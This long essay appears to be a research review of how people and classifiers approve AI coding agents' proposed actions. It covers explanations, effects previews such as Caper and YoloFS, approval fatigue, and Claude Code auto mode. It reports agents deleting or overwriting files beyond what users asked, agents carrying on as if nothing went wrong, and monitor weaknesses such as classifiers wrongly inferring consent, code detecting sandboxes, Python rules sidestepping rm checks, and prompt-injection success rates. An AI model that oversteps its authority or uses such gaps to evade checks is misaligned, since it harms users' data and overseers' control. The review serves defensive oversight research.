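Suppose a description wrongly explains `-l` as "ignore capital letters" but ends with "then deletes every file that matches". The approver still learns that whole files will be deleted. Another description, "Finds the customer's details in the exported files, removes them and logs the result", has no obvious mistake about an option but doesn't mention that everyone else's details in those files will be deleted too. This omission is more dangerous than the mistake about `-l`, because nothing on the screen prompts the approver to ask about it.

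Yu and colleagues sorted 100 faulty descriptions by Bash-Commenter according to their main error:

| Main error | Single-line commands | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Left out what an option or parameter does | 38% | 18% |
| Misunderstood what the command does | 24% | 28% |
| Correct in outline but missing important logic | 16% | 34% |
| Too general | 10% | 12% |
| Invented something | 8% | 6% |
| Poor language | 4% | 2% |

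The two kinds of omission (the first and third rows) make up just over half of the faults in both columns, and misunderstandings and inventions make up about a third. An approver who checks only whether each statement in a description is true would therefore miss many faults.

The paper says these 100 descriptions scored 1 or 2 for correctness in its human evaluation, but the published ratings contain only 68 such descriptions by Bash-Commenter, and the paper doesn't explain where the others came from. The percentages also describe only one specialised model, and a general model may make different mistakes.

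None of these categories separates a missing side effect, such as a deletion or a message to an outside server, from a missing detail about formatting. Nobody seems to have published a measure of how often generated explanations of shell commands omit side effects. Researchers could list everything each command writes, deletes or sends and count how many of these effects its explanation mentions. A completeness score can't replace this count, because an explanation that covers nine parts of a command and omits the tenth would look fairly complete even if the tenth part were `-delete`.

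Some of the paper's examples would matter to an approver. An earlier version of Bash-Commenter wrote a description that didn't mention that `find` also searches subfolders. If the command deleted files, an approver reading that description might not realize that it would delete everything in `/backups/keep` too. GPT-4.1 left out a pair of options that allow a command to handle file names containing spaces. This omission is harmless when the command includes the options. But a model that never mentions them might describe a command without them in the same words, and that command could split `old reports` into two names and delete the wrong files.

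### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a fairly accurate explanation may not help people decide. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports three experiments in which an AI recommended answers and people made the final decision. In two, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and in the third they answered questions from a law school admission test. Each version of each experiment had about 100 participants. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence level, while others also saw an explanation.

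The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. With beer reviews, for example, people were 82% accurate on their own, and the AI was 84% accurate. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy to 89% when they saw only its confidence, and to 88% when they also saw an explanation.

This average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, for beer reviews and law school questions, less accurate when it was wrong. For the law school questions, a researcher had written a short argument for each possible answer, right or wrong, in the same tone. Well-written reasons seem to have made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

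An agent that proposes an action is in effect recommending that the approver allow it. If explanations work the same way here, approvers will become readier to approve without getting better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. This will reduce false blocks but also lower the catch rate.

One possible remedy is to also show a reason against the recommendation. In a pilot with beer reviews, people followed the AI's wrong advice less often when the explanation also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, but this made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the main experiments. An approval request could similarly show a line such as "This command has no age limit for .dump files" beside the agent's reason for running it. The approver would then have something specific to check, but software would first have to find the right objection.

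*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. According to the paper, earlier studies mostly used tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little to gain from checking. The paper reports evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance without any added measure that forces people to think, and argues that the result depends on how much effort the task and the checking take.

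"Deletes backups older than 30 days" is hard to check, because the approver has to work through the `find` expression to see whether it is true, and by then they no longer need the explanation. The version with parentheses is much easier to check. An approver can see that the age test is in one group and the deletion is in the other, and can compare each group with the original command. Similarly, a good explanation of a script could quote the line `age * 60 * 60` and state that it converts hours to seconds, so the approver would have one line to check instead of 17.

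This argument doesn't cover people who can't read the command at all. They need an explanation most, but they are also the least able to notice a false one. They may be unable to check even the version with parentheses against the original, so they have to rely on the software that produced it.

### Faster review and false confidence

The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is closer to supervising an agent. Twelve employees of a large technology company reviewed finished runs by a web-browsing agent and decided whether each answer was correct. Each person judged four runs with an ordinary display of the agent's steps and screenshots, and four with a new display. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and a tick beside each requirement the agent had supposedly met. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

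| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the paper's accuracy and confidence figures. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the old one, and the small rise in correct decisions came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster but became more confident about the ones they missed.

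With the ordinary display, people who missed an error were less confident than those who rightly accepted a correct answer (3.6 against 5.0). With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident (4.8 and 4.7). If asked, these participants might well have said that the new display helped. A designer who tests an explanation by asking approvers how confident they feel could likewise wrongly conclude that it helps.

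The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers placed them by hand to match the agent's reasoning, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. One participant accepted results because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In an earlier study that tried three designs, participants found the smallest share of errors with the flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable.

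The study had only 12 participants, so all these effects are uncertain. The speed improvement could be due to chance, and the confidence effect is barely statistically significant. Participants could also use a browser and often redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays. An approver usually can't check an action by doing it first. But an approver judges one action rather than a long record of finished steps, so an explanation might be easier to check.

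### Which text should be authoritative

These results support a simple rule about who writes an approval request. Software should produce the authoritative part from the action itself, and the request should label the agent's account as the agent's. For the backup command, the request could look like this:

```
COMMAND
find /backups -mtime +30 -name '*.gz' -o -name '*.dump' -delete

GROUPING, ADDED BY SOFTWARE
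(older than 30 days AND named *.gz)  OR  (named *.dump AND delete it)

THE AGENT'S EXPLANATION, NOT CHECKED
Deletes backups older than 30 days to free disk space.
```

The agent's sentence is still worth showing, because only the agent can report why it wants to run the command. It is also useful when it contradicts the rest of the request. Here the agent claims that the command deletes only old backups, but the grouping shows no age limit for `.dump` files. An approver who can compare the two has a good reason to refuse, even without being sure which is right.

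In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that language models acting as approvers caught far more harmful actions when software produced the request from the call itself and marked the agent's explanation as untrusted. The closest evidence from people is the study by Hossain and colleagues. Their statement of consequences also came from recorded events rather than the agent's account, but they didn't compare it with one written by the agent.

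How far software can follow the rule depends on the form of the action. For a typed call, it can fill in a tested template and look up what each identifier refers to. For a shell command, it can show the exact text and, for a few programs, how its parts are grouped. For a script, the only fully reliable text may be the code itself, although software can highlight the lines that delete files or contact other computers. Software can add a separate language model's description to any of these, but that description also needs a label because the model may have misread the action.

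Labeling the agent's explanation "Not checked" may not be enough, because the warning would appear on every request and people get used to such warnings. The explanation would often be the easiest part to read, so a busy approver might read only that. Putting it last, below the text that the software produced, would at least keep the approver from seeing it first.

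## Showing what the action would change

An approver may read a correct explanation of a command and still not know what the command will change, because that can depend on files the request doesn't show. Software can give the approver an effects preview, a report of what the action would change, by doing a dry run or a trial run that it can undo.

### The same command in two projects

`make` is a tool that programmers use to build software. Each project has a Makefile, which lists the commands that `make` should run for each named job. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a user who asks an agent to remove the files left over from the last build and compile the program again. The agent proposes this:

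```
make clean && make
```

In one project, the `clean` job deletes only the `build` folder, and the second half of the command recreates it. In another, `clean` deletes the source code and the project's version history.

An approver who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart, however well they know the shell. Their d′ is zero, as it was for the typed call with policy rp-7f3a. The effect of `npm run analyze` also depends on a file that the command doesn't name. Players of the browser game approved this command more often than any other harmful one.

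A careful approver could open the Makefile and would see the deletion if it is written there. But the Makefile may instead run a script that runs another script, or a compiled program that people can't read. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust. The approval request shows only this ordinary build command, but if the program relies on a malicious package, that package's build script can read the user's secret login key and change the shell's settings.

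### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse, which cover 13 agent products and run from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause harm.

Users' approvals were a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. The other 25 were among the 31 reports with uninformative approval requests. Software filters that judge commands by their text had a similar problem in 52 reports, where they checked the command but failed to detect its effect.

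The text of a command can also make a simple change look complicated. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval request showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The only change was from "hello" to "replaced" on one line, which anyone could have checked.

Among the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Of the reports that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss of at least some data. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction. Asking the agent afterwards what it changed is therefore a poor substitute for a record of the changes.

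An earlier draft by Zhong and colleagues attributes 65% of the damage to shell commands, but that doesn't show they are riskier than other forms, since agents may use them more. One reason to be cautious about all these figures is that an agent labelled most of the reports, although the researchers labelled the first 100 themselves and reviewed the rest.

### Four ways to get a preview

| Kind of preview | How software gets it | Best suited to |
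|---|---|---|
| Dry-run option | The program lists what it would do | A single shell command |
| Plan | A tool compares the current setup with the wanted one | Commands and typed calls that change cloud servers |
| Staged changes | Software holds back file changes until someone reviews them | Scripts, file edits and long tasks |
| Trial run with rollback | Software runs the action in a copy and discards the result if the approver refuses | Shell commands and scripts that run unfamiliar code |

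A dry run takes the least work of these, but only some programs offer one. `rsync --dry-run` lists the files that `rsync` would copy or delete, while `rm` has no such option. `find` has none either, but replacing `-delete` with `-print` lists the files instead of deleting them. This shows that the faulty backup command would delete every `.dump` file and no `.gz` files.

Removing `-delete` would produce a different list. When an expression contains no action, `find` prints every file for which the whole expression is true, so the list would also include the old `.gz` files. This preview would match the user's request more closely than the real command does. The developer of an approval step therefore needs to check that a dry run selects files the same way the action does.

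Dry runs are also unreliable for chained commands, because each dry run starts from the files as they are now. `make -n` prints the commands that `make` would run. A dry run of `make clean` would show the command that deletes the source code if that command is in the Makefile, but if the Makefile calls a script to do it, the dry run may show only the call. A dry run of the `make` that follows may report that there is nothing to build, because the old build is still there.

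Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud servers and databases, makes a preview part of normal work. The user writes a file describing the setup they want, and `terraform plan` compares it with what exists and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. The plan can show, for example, that a seemingly small edit such as renaming a storage bucket would destroy the bucket and create an empty one. It covers only the resources that Terraform manages and doesn't show which customers rely on them.

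Staging works for any program that changes files, even one without a preview feature. YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built after studying the reports, sends every change an agent makes to a separate store. The agent sees and works with the changed files, while the originals stay as they were. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them to the original files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes. Recording a deletion takes almost no space, because YoloFS only marks the file as absent.

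YoloFS also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it return to an earlier state. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a build job that also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 projects. In the other 3, it saw the changes and accepted them. One of these had a deployment script that copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of deployment.

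The changes in those three projects were still waiting for the user's review. But no people took part in the test, and a preview of a deletion helps only if the reader recognises that the deletion is wrong. A person could easily reason as the agent did and miss the mistake.

A trial run applies the same technique to one action at a time. The Linux program `try` runs a command without changing the real files, reports which files it would have changed, and offers to apply the changes (Horowitz and Heer, *ShellVis*, 2026). Horowitz and Heer's own tool, ShellVis, does this for each line of a script. In their example, a user writes a script to sort photos into folders by year but forgets to create the folders, so the script renames one photo to "2022" and then overwrites it with the next photo from that year. ShellVis shows this beside the faulty line, and the real photos are unchanged.

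The ShellVis prototype protects files that a script names by relative path, but not those it names by full path, so `rm /backups/old.gz` would delete the real file during the trial run. A trial run that only partly contains an action's effects is more dangerous than no trial run, because the approver believes that nothing has happened yet.

### A preview of the backup request

Suppose again that the backup folder holds 45 nights of backups, and that it is now 3 p.m. on 15 June. Each night adds a 4 GB database copy and a 1 GB archive of documents. A preview of the faulty shell command could look like this:

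```
WOULD DELETE 45 of 90 files in /backups

Oldest:     2 May, 02:00
Newest:     15 June, 02:00 (13 hours ago)
Total size: 180 GB
Database copies left: 0 of 45
Document archives left: 45 of 45
```

An approver can refuse this without knowing what `-o` means, because the user asked to delete backups older than 30 days and the newest file on the list is 13 hours old.

The same preview would work for all three forms:

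| | Files deleted | Oldest | Newest | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | 30 | 2 May | 16 May | 75 GB |
| Shell command | 45 | 2 May | 15 June | 180 GB |
| Script | 88 | 2 May | 14 June | 220 GB |
| Typed call | 88 | 2 May | 14 June | 220 GB |

The newest date is the most useful line. A count of 45 would look odd only to someone who had worked out that it should be 30. The total size could mislead, since someone whose disk is filling up would welcome 180 GB of free space. The oldest date is the same in every row, although for another task it might show that a command would affect files from years ago.

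With this preview, the approver no longer has to work out the effect from a `find` expression, a multiplication or a policy identifier. The form of the action still affects who can produce the preview. For a command or script that changes local files, the agent's software can run the action on a copy of the files without first analyzing what it does. For a typed call to an outside service, the code and data are on someone else's computers, so the service's developer has to provide the preview, as in the redesigned version of `delete_backups`.

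### Caper, a test of previews on a model

The best measurements of what a preview adds come from Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built for shell commands. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and Caper handles each command it proposes in five steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there without network access. A tracing program records the files the command uses, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts. Caper holds back the command's output, so the agent doesn't see it yet.
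3. It condenses this record into a report of at most 8 KiB, or about 8,000 characters. The report lists changed files, with the changed lines of small text files, as well as attempted connections and any reading of passwords or keys. It also gives counts of what it leaves out.
4. The approver, a language model, reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a short reason.
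5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one test, the agent ran `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests that it checks a project's dependencies. The report showed that it read a file of secrets and tried to reach outside addresses, and the approver blocked it. The report was 3.4 KB, compared with 165 KB for the raw record of the command.

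Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which an agent working on a development request can cause a particular kind of harm, such as leaking a password. The second, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a harmless version with the same request and command, in which only the tool's code differs.

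| | Harm in SABER | Harm from a tool | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Six other systems | 14.8% to 21.2% | 35.3% to 94.1% | 0% to 15.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Each half of YoloFS-Ext has about 100 tasks, so the 95% intervals are wide. They run from 4.0% to 14.7% for Caper's harm rate and from 0.2% to 5.3% for its false-block rate. Caper's advantage over the other systems is still too large to be due to chance.

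The comparison favours Caper in some ways. Wu and colleagues created YoloFS-Ext themselves, and the harm in it is always a changed or missing file, which Caper's report is designed to show. They also corrected SABER's scoring, although Caper still did best under the original scoring (9.0%, against at least 16.0%). YoloFS's 35.3% includes damage that a user could still have rejected at the final review. Claude Code's auto mode, another of the six, ran its classifier on an OpenAI model rather than Anthropic's own.

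Caper had a low false-block rate, but it still blocked 23.7% of all commands in SABER. The agent completed 48.6% of the tasks without harm, compared with 57.4% when nothing needed approval. Some blocks were necessary, but others probably prevented legitimate work.

### Observed and predicted effects

Wu and colleagues then varied what the approver saw in YoloFS-Ext:

| Approver | Information besides the command | Harm | Harmless twins blocked |
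|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | None | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Main model | Conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Main model | Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Main model | Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Main model | Observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Weaker model | Conversation | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker model | Conversation and observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

A language model predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it referred to. With these predictions, the approver prevented about as much harm as it did with observed effects, but it still blocked most of the harmless twins, including every one whose tool was a compiled program, which the model couldn't read. Only observed effects helped the approver tell harmful tools from harmless ones.

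The approver also did better with the report alone (1.0% harm) than with the report and the conversation (7.8%). Perhaps it found reasons in the conversation to excuse the damage. This may not apply to other tasks, because in YoloFS-Ext the harm is always to a file that the user didn't mention in the request. To tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one, an approver has to know what the user asked for.

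A report of what an action would change needs to show the contents of changed files, not just their names. Without the changed lines, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, and the whole increase came from tools that overwrote a file. A missing file is obvious in a list, but an overwritten one shows up only as a change in size.

### What this suggests about people

The approver in all of these tests was a language model, so any benefit to people is an inference. Part of that inference is well founded, because nobody can distinguish two versions of `make clean` when the command text is the same, and a preview makes them look different. The rest depends on whether people read the preview and understand it.

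With the report, the weaker model blocked far fewer harmless commands, but it didn't prevent more harm and may have prevented less. A preview could likewise reassure a hurried person about harmless actions without helping them notice harmful ones. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was clearly dangerous from its text, and a preview would have helped only those who stopped to read it.

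People like previews. Horowitz and Heer tested ShellVis with seven people who had between 1 and 20 years of shell experience. All seven found it helpful, and participants reported feeling safer and more confident. But the study didn't measure whether they avoided more mistakes, and people can feel more confident while missing just as many errors, as they did in the experiment with the web-browsing agent. The closest evidence that people make better decisions comes from Hossain and colleagues' study of displays for typed calls, which used written scenarios rather than real trial runs.

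### Messages, payments and other outside effects

A trial run can undo only what happens inside the copy. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) points out that restoring a snapshot of the files doesn't unsend a web request. If an agent rents a cloud server, the software has to send another request to shut it down. That limits the cost, but the agent has still rented the server, and there may be no way to reverse an email or a payment to a stranger.

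*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that keeps local changes in a separate copy until someone commits them. When a tool changes something Cordon can't restore, Cordon either blocks the action or records that it went beyond what Cordon can restore. An approval request could list the changes that the software can still undo separately from those it can't.

For a message, the best preview is the message itself, with its recipients and attachments. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, reports that nearly all were unhappy when, in one task, the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The same students didn't want interruptions while the agent searched for files. A payment preview can show the amount, the recipient and the balance that would remain. A typed call suits these actions because its fields already hold most of what the approver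 needs, whereas a script may not assemble the message until it runs.

Turning off the network makes a trial run safe but incomplete. A script that downloads a price list and then updates a shop's database may stop at the download, so the preview would show no changes to the database. Wu and colleagues suggest letting the trial reach approved services, such as those that supply software packages, or sending its requests to a program that records them and returns placeholder responses. A script whose later steps depend on those responses may behave differently in the trial than in the real run.

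### Changes between preview and run

Suppose the approver sees an accurate list of 30 old backups and leaves the request open over lunch. Meanwhile, a colleague copies last year's accounts database into `/backups`, and the file keeps its original date. If the agent's command searches the folder again once approved, it also deletes that file, which wasn't on the list.

The software can avoid this by deleting only the files on the approved list. Similarly, Terraform can save a plan and won't apply it if its record of the setup has changed since. Caper avoids a second run by keeping the result of the first. Committing a saved result could overwrite an edit that someone else made to the same files while the approver was deciding, so the software should first check that the originals haven't changed.

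Harmful code can also do no harm during the trial. A tool might detect that it is in a sandbox, or plant a program that does nothing until the next build. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it in these ways.

### Keeping the preview short

A complete preview can be as hard to read as the script it describes. When Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on the realistic job of building and changing the Linux kernel, the final commit contained more than 100,000 files. A list that long is impractical to check by hand, so a harmful change to one file would be easy to miss.

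Caper's reports are much shorter, with a median of 0.9 KB, or about 150 words of ordinary English. A report at the 8 KiB limit would be about 1,400 words, which takes five or six minutes to read. Spending that long is reasonable before deleting a database but not before every build. Wu and colleagues also designed the reports for a model rather than for people, who can get bored reading them.

Grouping files by folder shortens a preview, but a line like "`project/`: 4,000 files changed" could include the deletion of the only copy of someone's notes. It seems safer to group only files that the command created or that a build can recreate. The preview can then list deletions, overwritten files and anything outside the project folder at the top, one by one if there are few enough.

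The backup preview is short because someone who knew the task chose in advance what to show. The developer of a typed call can do this for each function. For an unfamiliar script, the software has to select facts without that knowledge, and a general summary might give the number of files and their total size but leave out the date of the newest file.

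## How many approvals each form demands

Even a short and accurate preview takes time to read, so an approver's work also depends on how often the agent asks for approval. Suppose a company wants to archive the files of 20 former clients. For each client, the agent must copy the files to an archive, check the copy and delete the originals, which makes 60 steps. With typed calls, it asks 60 times unless a rule exempts some of the calls. With shell commands, it can chain each client's three steps and ask 20 times, and with a script it asks once.

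Fewer requests mean that each answer covers more, so one "Yes" to the script permits 20 deletions. But refusing the script leaves every file where it was, while an approver who refuses the 40th typed call is too late to save the 13 clients' files the agent has already deleted. Step-by-step approval does let the approver see whether each copy passed its check before allowing the deletion. The approver of a script has to judge in advance whether the code handles a failed check properly.

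Long runs of requests also lead people to stop answering them. Zhong and colleagues describe users who turn approvals off because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

### One review or sixty

Suppose exactly one of the 60 steps is harmful, and it is equally likely to be any of them. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Applying 17% to the first 50 steps and 5% to the last ten gives the chance that the approver refuses the harmful one:

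(50/60 × 17%) + (10/60 × 5%) = 14.2% + 0.8% = 15%

A single review of the script does better only if the approver catches the harmful step more than 15% of the time.

The rate probably fell gradually, so using 17% for all of the first 50 steps probably makes the result too high. If the rate fell steadily from 17% to 5%, it would average 11% over those steps, and the result would be 10%. The rates come from clearly dangerous shell commands, so they may not apply to typed calls. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw short descriptions of actions caught 45% of the harmful ones. If approvers did as well with typed calls, a script review would have to catch more than 45% of harmful actions to do better.

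Nobody has measured how often approvers catch a harmful step in an agent's script. In the code review experiments, reviewers who hadn't been told to look for security problems found between 21% and 65% of the planted flaws, but reviewing was their main task. An approver who clicks through a script as quickly as a shell command may well catch fewer than 15% of harmful steps.

The script leaves more time for careful reading. Its loop handles all 20 clients with the same few lines, so the script might be only 15 lines long. Reading it would take about four and a half minutes at the slow pace that code review research recommends. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 requests. At that pace, 60 requests would take about eight minutes.

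The comparison changes if the agent repeats a mistake. Suppose it has the wrong list, and all 20 clients are current. With separate requests and the same refusal rates, the approver has a 96% chance of refusing at least one of the 20 deletions, but by then the agent will have deleted about five clients' files, on average. These figures assume that each decision is independent, but someone who has accepted the first deletion will probably accept the next, so the real result is likely to be worse. The script gives the approver only one chance to refuse, but a refusal prevents any loss.

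### What Claude Code's users do

Usage figures that Anthropic published in August 2026 show how people respond to frequent requests:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Approval requests that users approved | 97% |
| Approval requests that users refused | 3% |
| Plans that users refused | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Had a rule covering a whole interpreter, such as Python | 43% |
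| Had a rule allowing any shell command | 5% |
| Users who had turned checks off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with checks off | 25% |

It isn't clear whether the 43% and the 5% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent run nearly anything. If only of rule writers, about 21% of users had a rule for a whole interpreter. The practice is common either way. The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

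In Manual mode, a rule such as `Bash(python:*)` removes the approval step for Python scripts. It also makes the remaining approval requests easier to bypass, because the agent can delete a folder with a line of Python without the approval that `rm` would have needed.

As with Windows prompts, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how attentive users are. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an earlier rate of 93%. The rise to 97% could mean users had become less attentive or the agent was proposing fewer bad actions. The two figures may also cover different groups of users.

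### Why refused plans aren't the same as caught harm

Users refused plans 13 times as often as individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which may be true, but the figures don't show that users catch more harm in plans.

A user can object to any step in a plan. If users objected to 3% of steps, independently of one another, they would object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39). The same level of scrutiny could therefore produce a 3% refusal rate for individual steps and a 39% refusal rate for whole plans.

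Refusing a plan is also the normal way to revise it. In Claude Code, the user picks "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change. A user who wants a different name for a new file picks the same option as one who has noticed a dangerous deletion. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the refused plans were harmful, or how many harmful plans users approved.

### What developers report

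Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among careful code reviewers, the share was 61%. By kind of action, it ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, a group that includes many typed calls.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom generally approved more actions without close review, and they didn't make up for it with other safeguards. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported less careful approval than the others for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who inspected diffs when reviewing code were more careful about four kinds, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which would be a reason to include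 previews in approval requests. But careful people may simply be more likely to read diffs.

The survey didn't measure how many requests each developer received, so it can't show that frequent requests caused less careful approval. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible.

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handled requests. More than one answer was possible:

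| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

About 77% also said they checked more carefully when an action would write or delete something or gain wider rights, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another approved requests without much thought because of deadlines.

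Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence of what a user wants. Someone who has clicked "Allow" on 30 emails may trust the agent with email or may just be in a hurry. If a tool turns those clicks into a standing permission, it could permanently approve actions that the user allowed only out of habit or fatigue.

### Rules that people write in advance

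Setting rules before the work starts might avoid this problem, because people can make the decision when they aren't busy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Of the simulated assistant's 18 actions, seven went beyond the user's request. One group judged every action. For a second group, a language model let eight ordinary actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the person. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

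| Group | Requests per person | Overreaching requests approved | All overreaching actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 60% | 142 s |
| Model chose what to ask | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 54% | 120 s |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 40% | 129 s |

People who wrote rules received fewer requests than people who judged every action, but they blocked less overreach, by 20.1 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1). Writing the rules also took time, so the overall time saved was small enough that it could be due to chance.

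Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until an action came up. Participants then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule. Perhaps people became less careful because they felt their rules already protected them, but the experiment can't show this. The requests they saw were also a selected sample, because they included only actions for which the person had chosen "ask".

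"Ask" is a reasonable choice when categories are broad. A "never spend money" rule would have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride the user wanted. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. The participants didn't know what the assistant would later try to read, so keeping the decision open may have seemed safer.

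The group with the model received about half as many requests as the group that judged everything, and most of those requests were for overreaching actions, but they were no better at refusing them. Asking less often didn't by itself make people more careful. However, 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer requests could still help over a full working day.

### Automated review as an alternative

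Anthropic has reduced the number of requests people must answer by using a model to answer most of them. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a research preview in March and announced general availability in July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of Anthropic's plans.

From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the default on every plan. Organizations can turn it off, and sessions under Anthropic's configuration for health data normally start in Manual mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

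Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without a classifier check. For most other actions, the classifier makes a quick first decision that errs towards blocking, then reconsiders more carefully anything it would block. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

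If those rates held for the archive job, the classifier would have an 83% chance of catching the one harmful step, and it would block a harmless step in roughly one job in four. These figures aren't directly comparable with the approver's 15%, because the 52 actions, unlike the trial's commands, came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. They therefore leave out harm that nobody noticed.

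In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Salerno and colleagues warn of the same mistake in software that learns from repeated approvals.

The form of the action also affects how well the classifier can evaluate it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the code, whereas a person may see only `python cleanup.py`. Typed calls with opaque arguments are harder to evaluate. In the version Anthropic described, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the results of those calls. Even if the agent had looked up policy rp-7f3a, the classifier would not have received the result showing that the policy keeps only 30 hours of backups. Anthropic has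 since given the classifier more information for some actions, such as the state of a project before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, but this comparison has limits. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. More importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm across all sessions.

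In a test that Anthropic paid for, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access in Codex, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks turned off, so this result provides little evidence about Anthropic's classifier.

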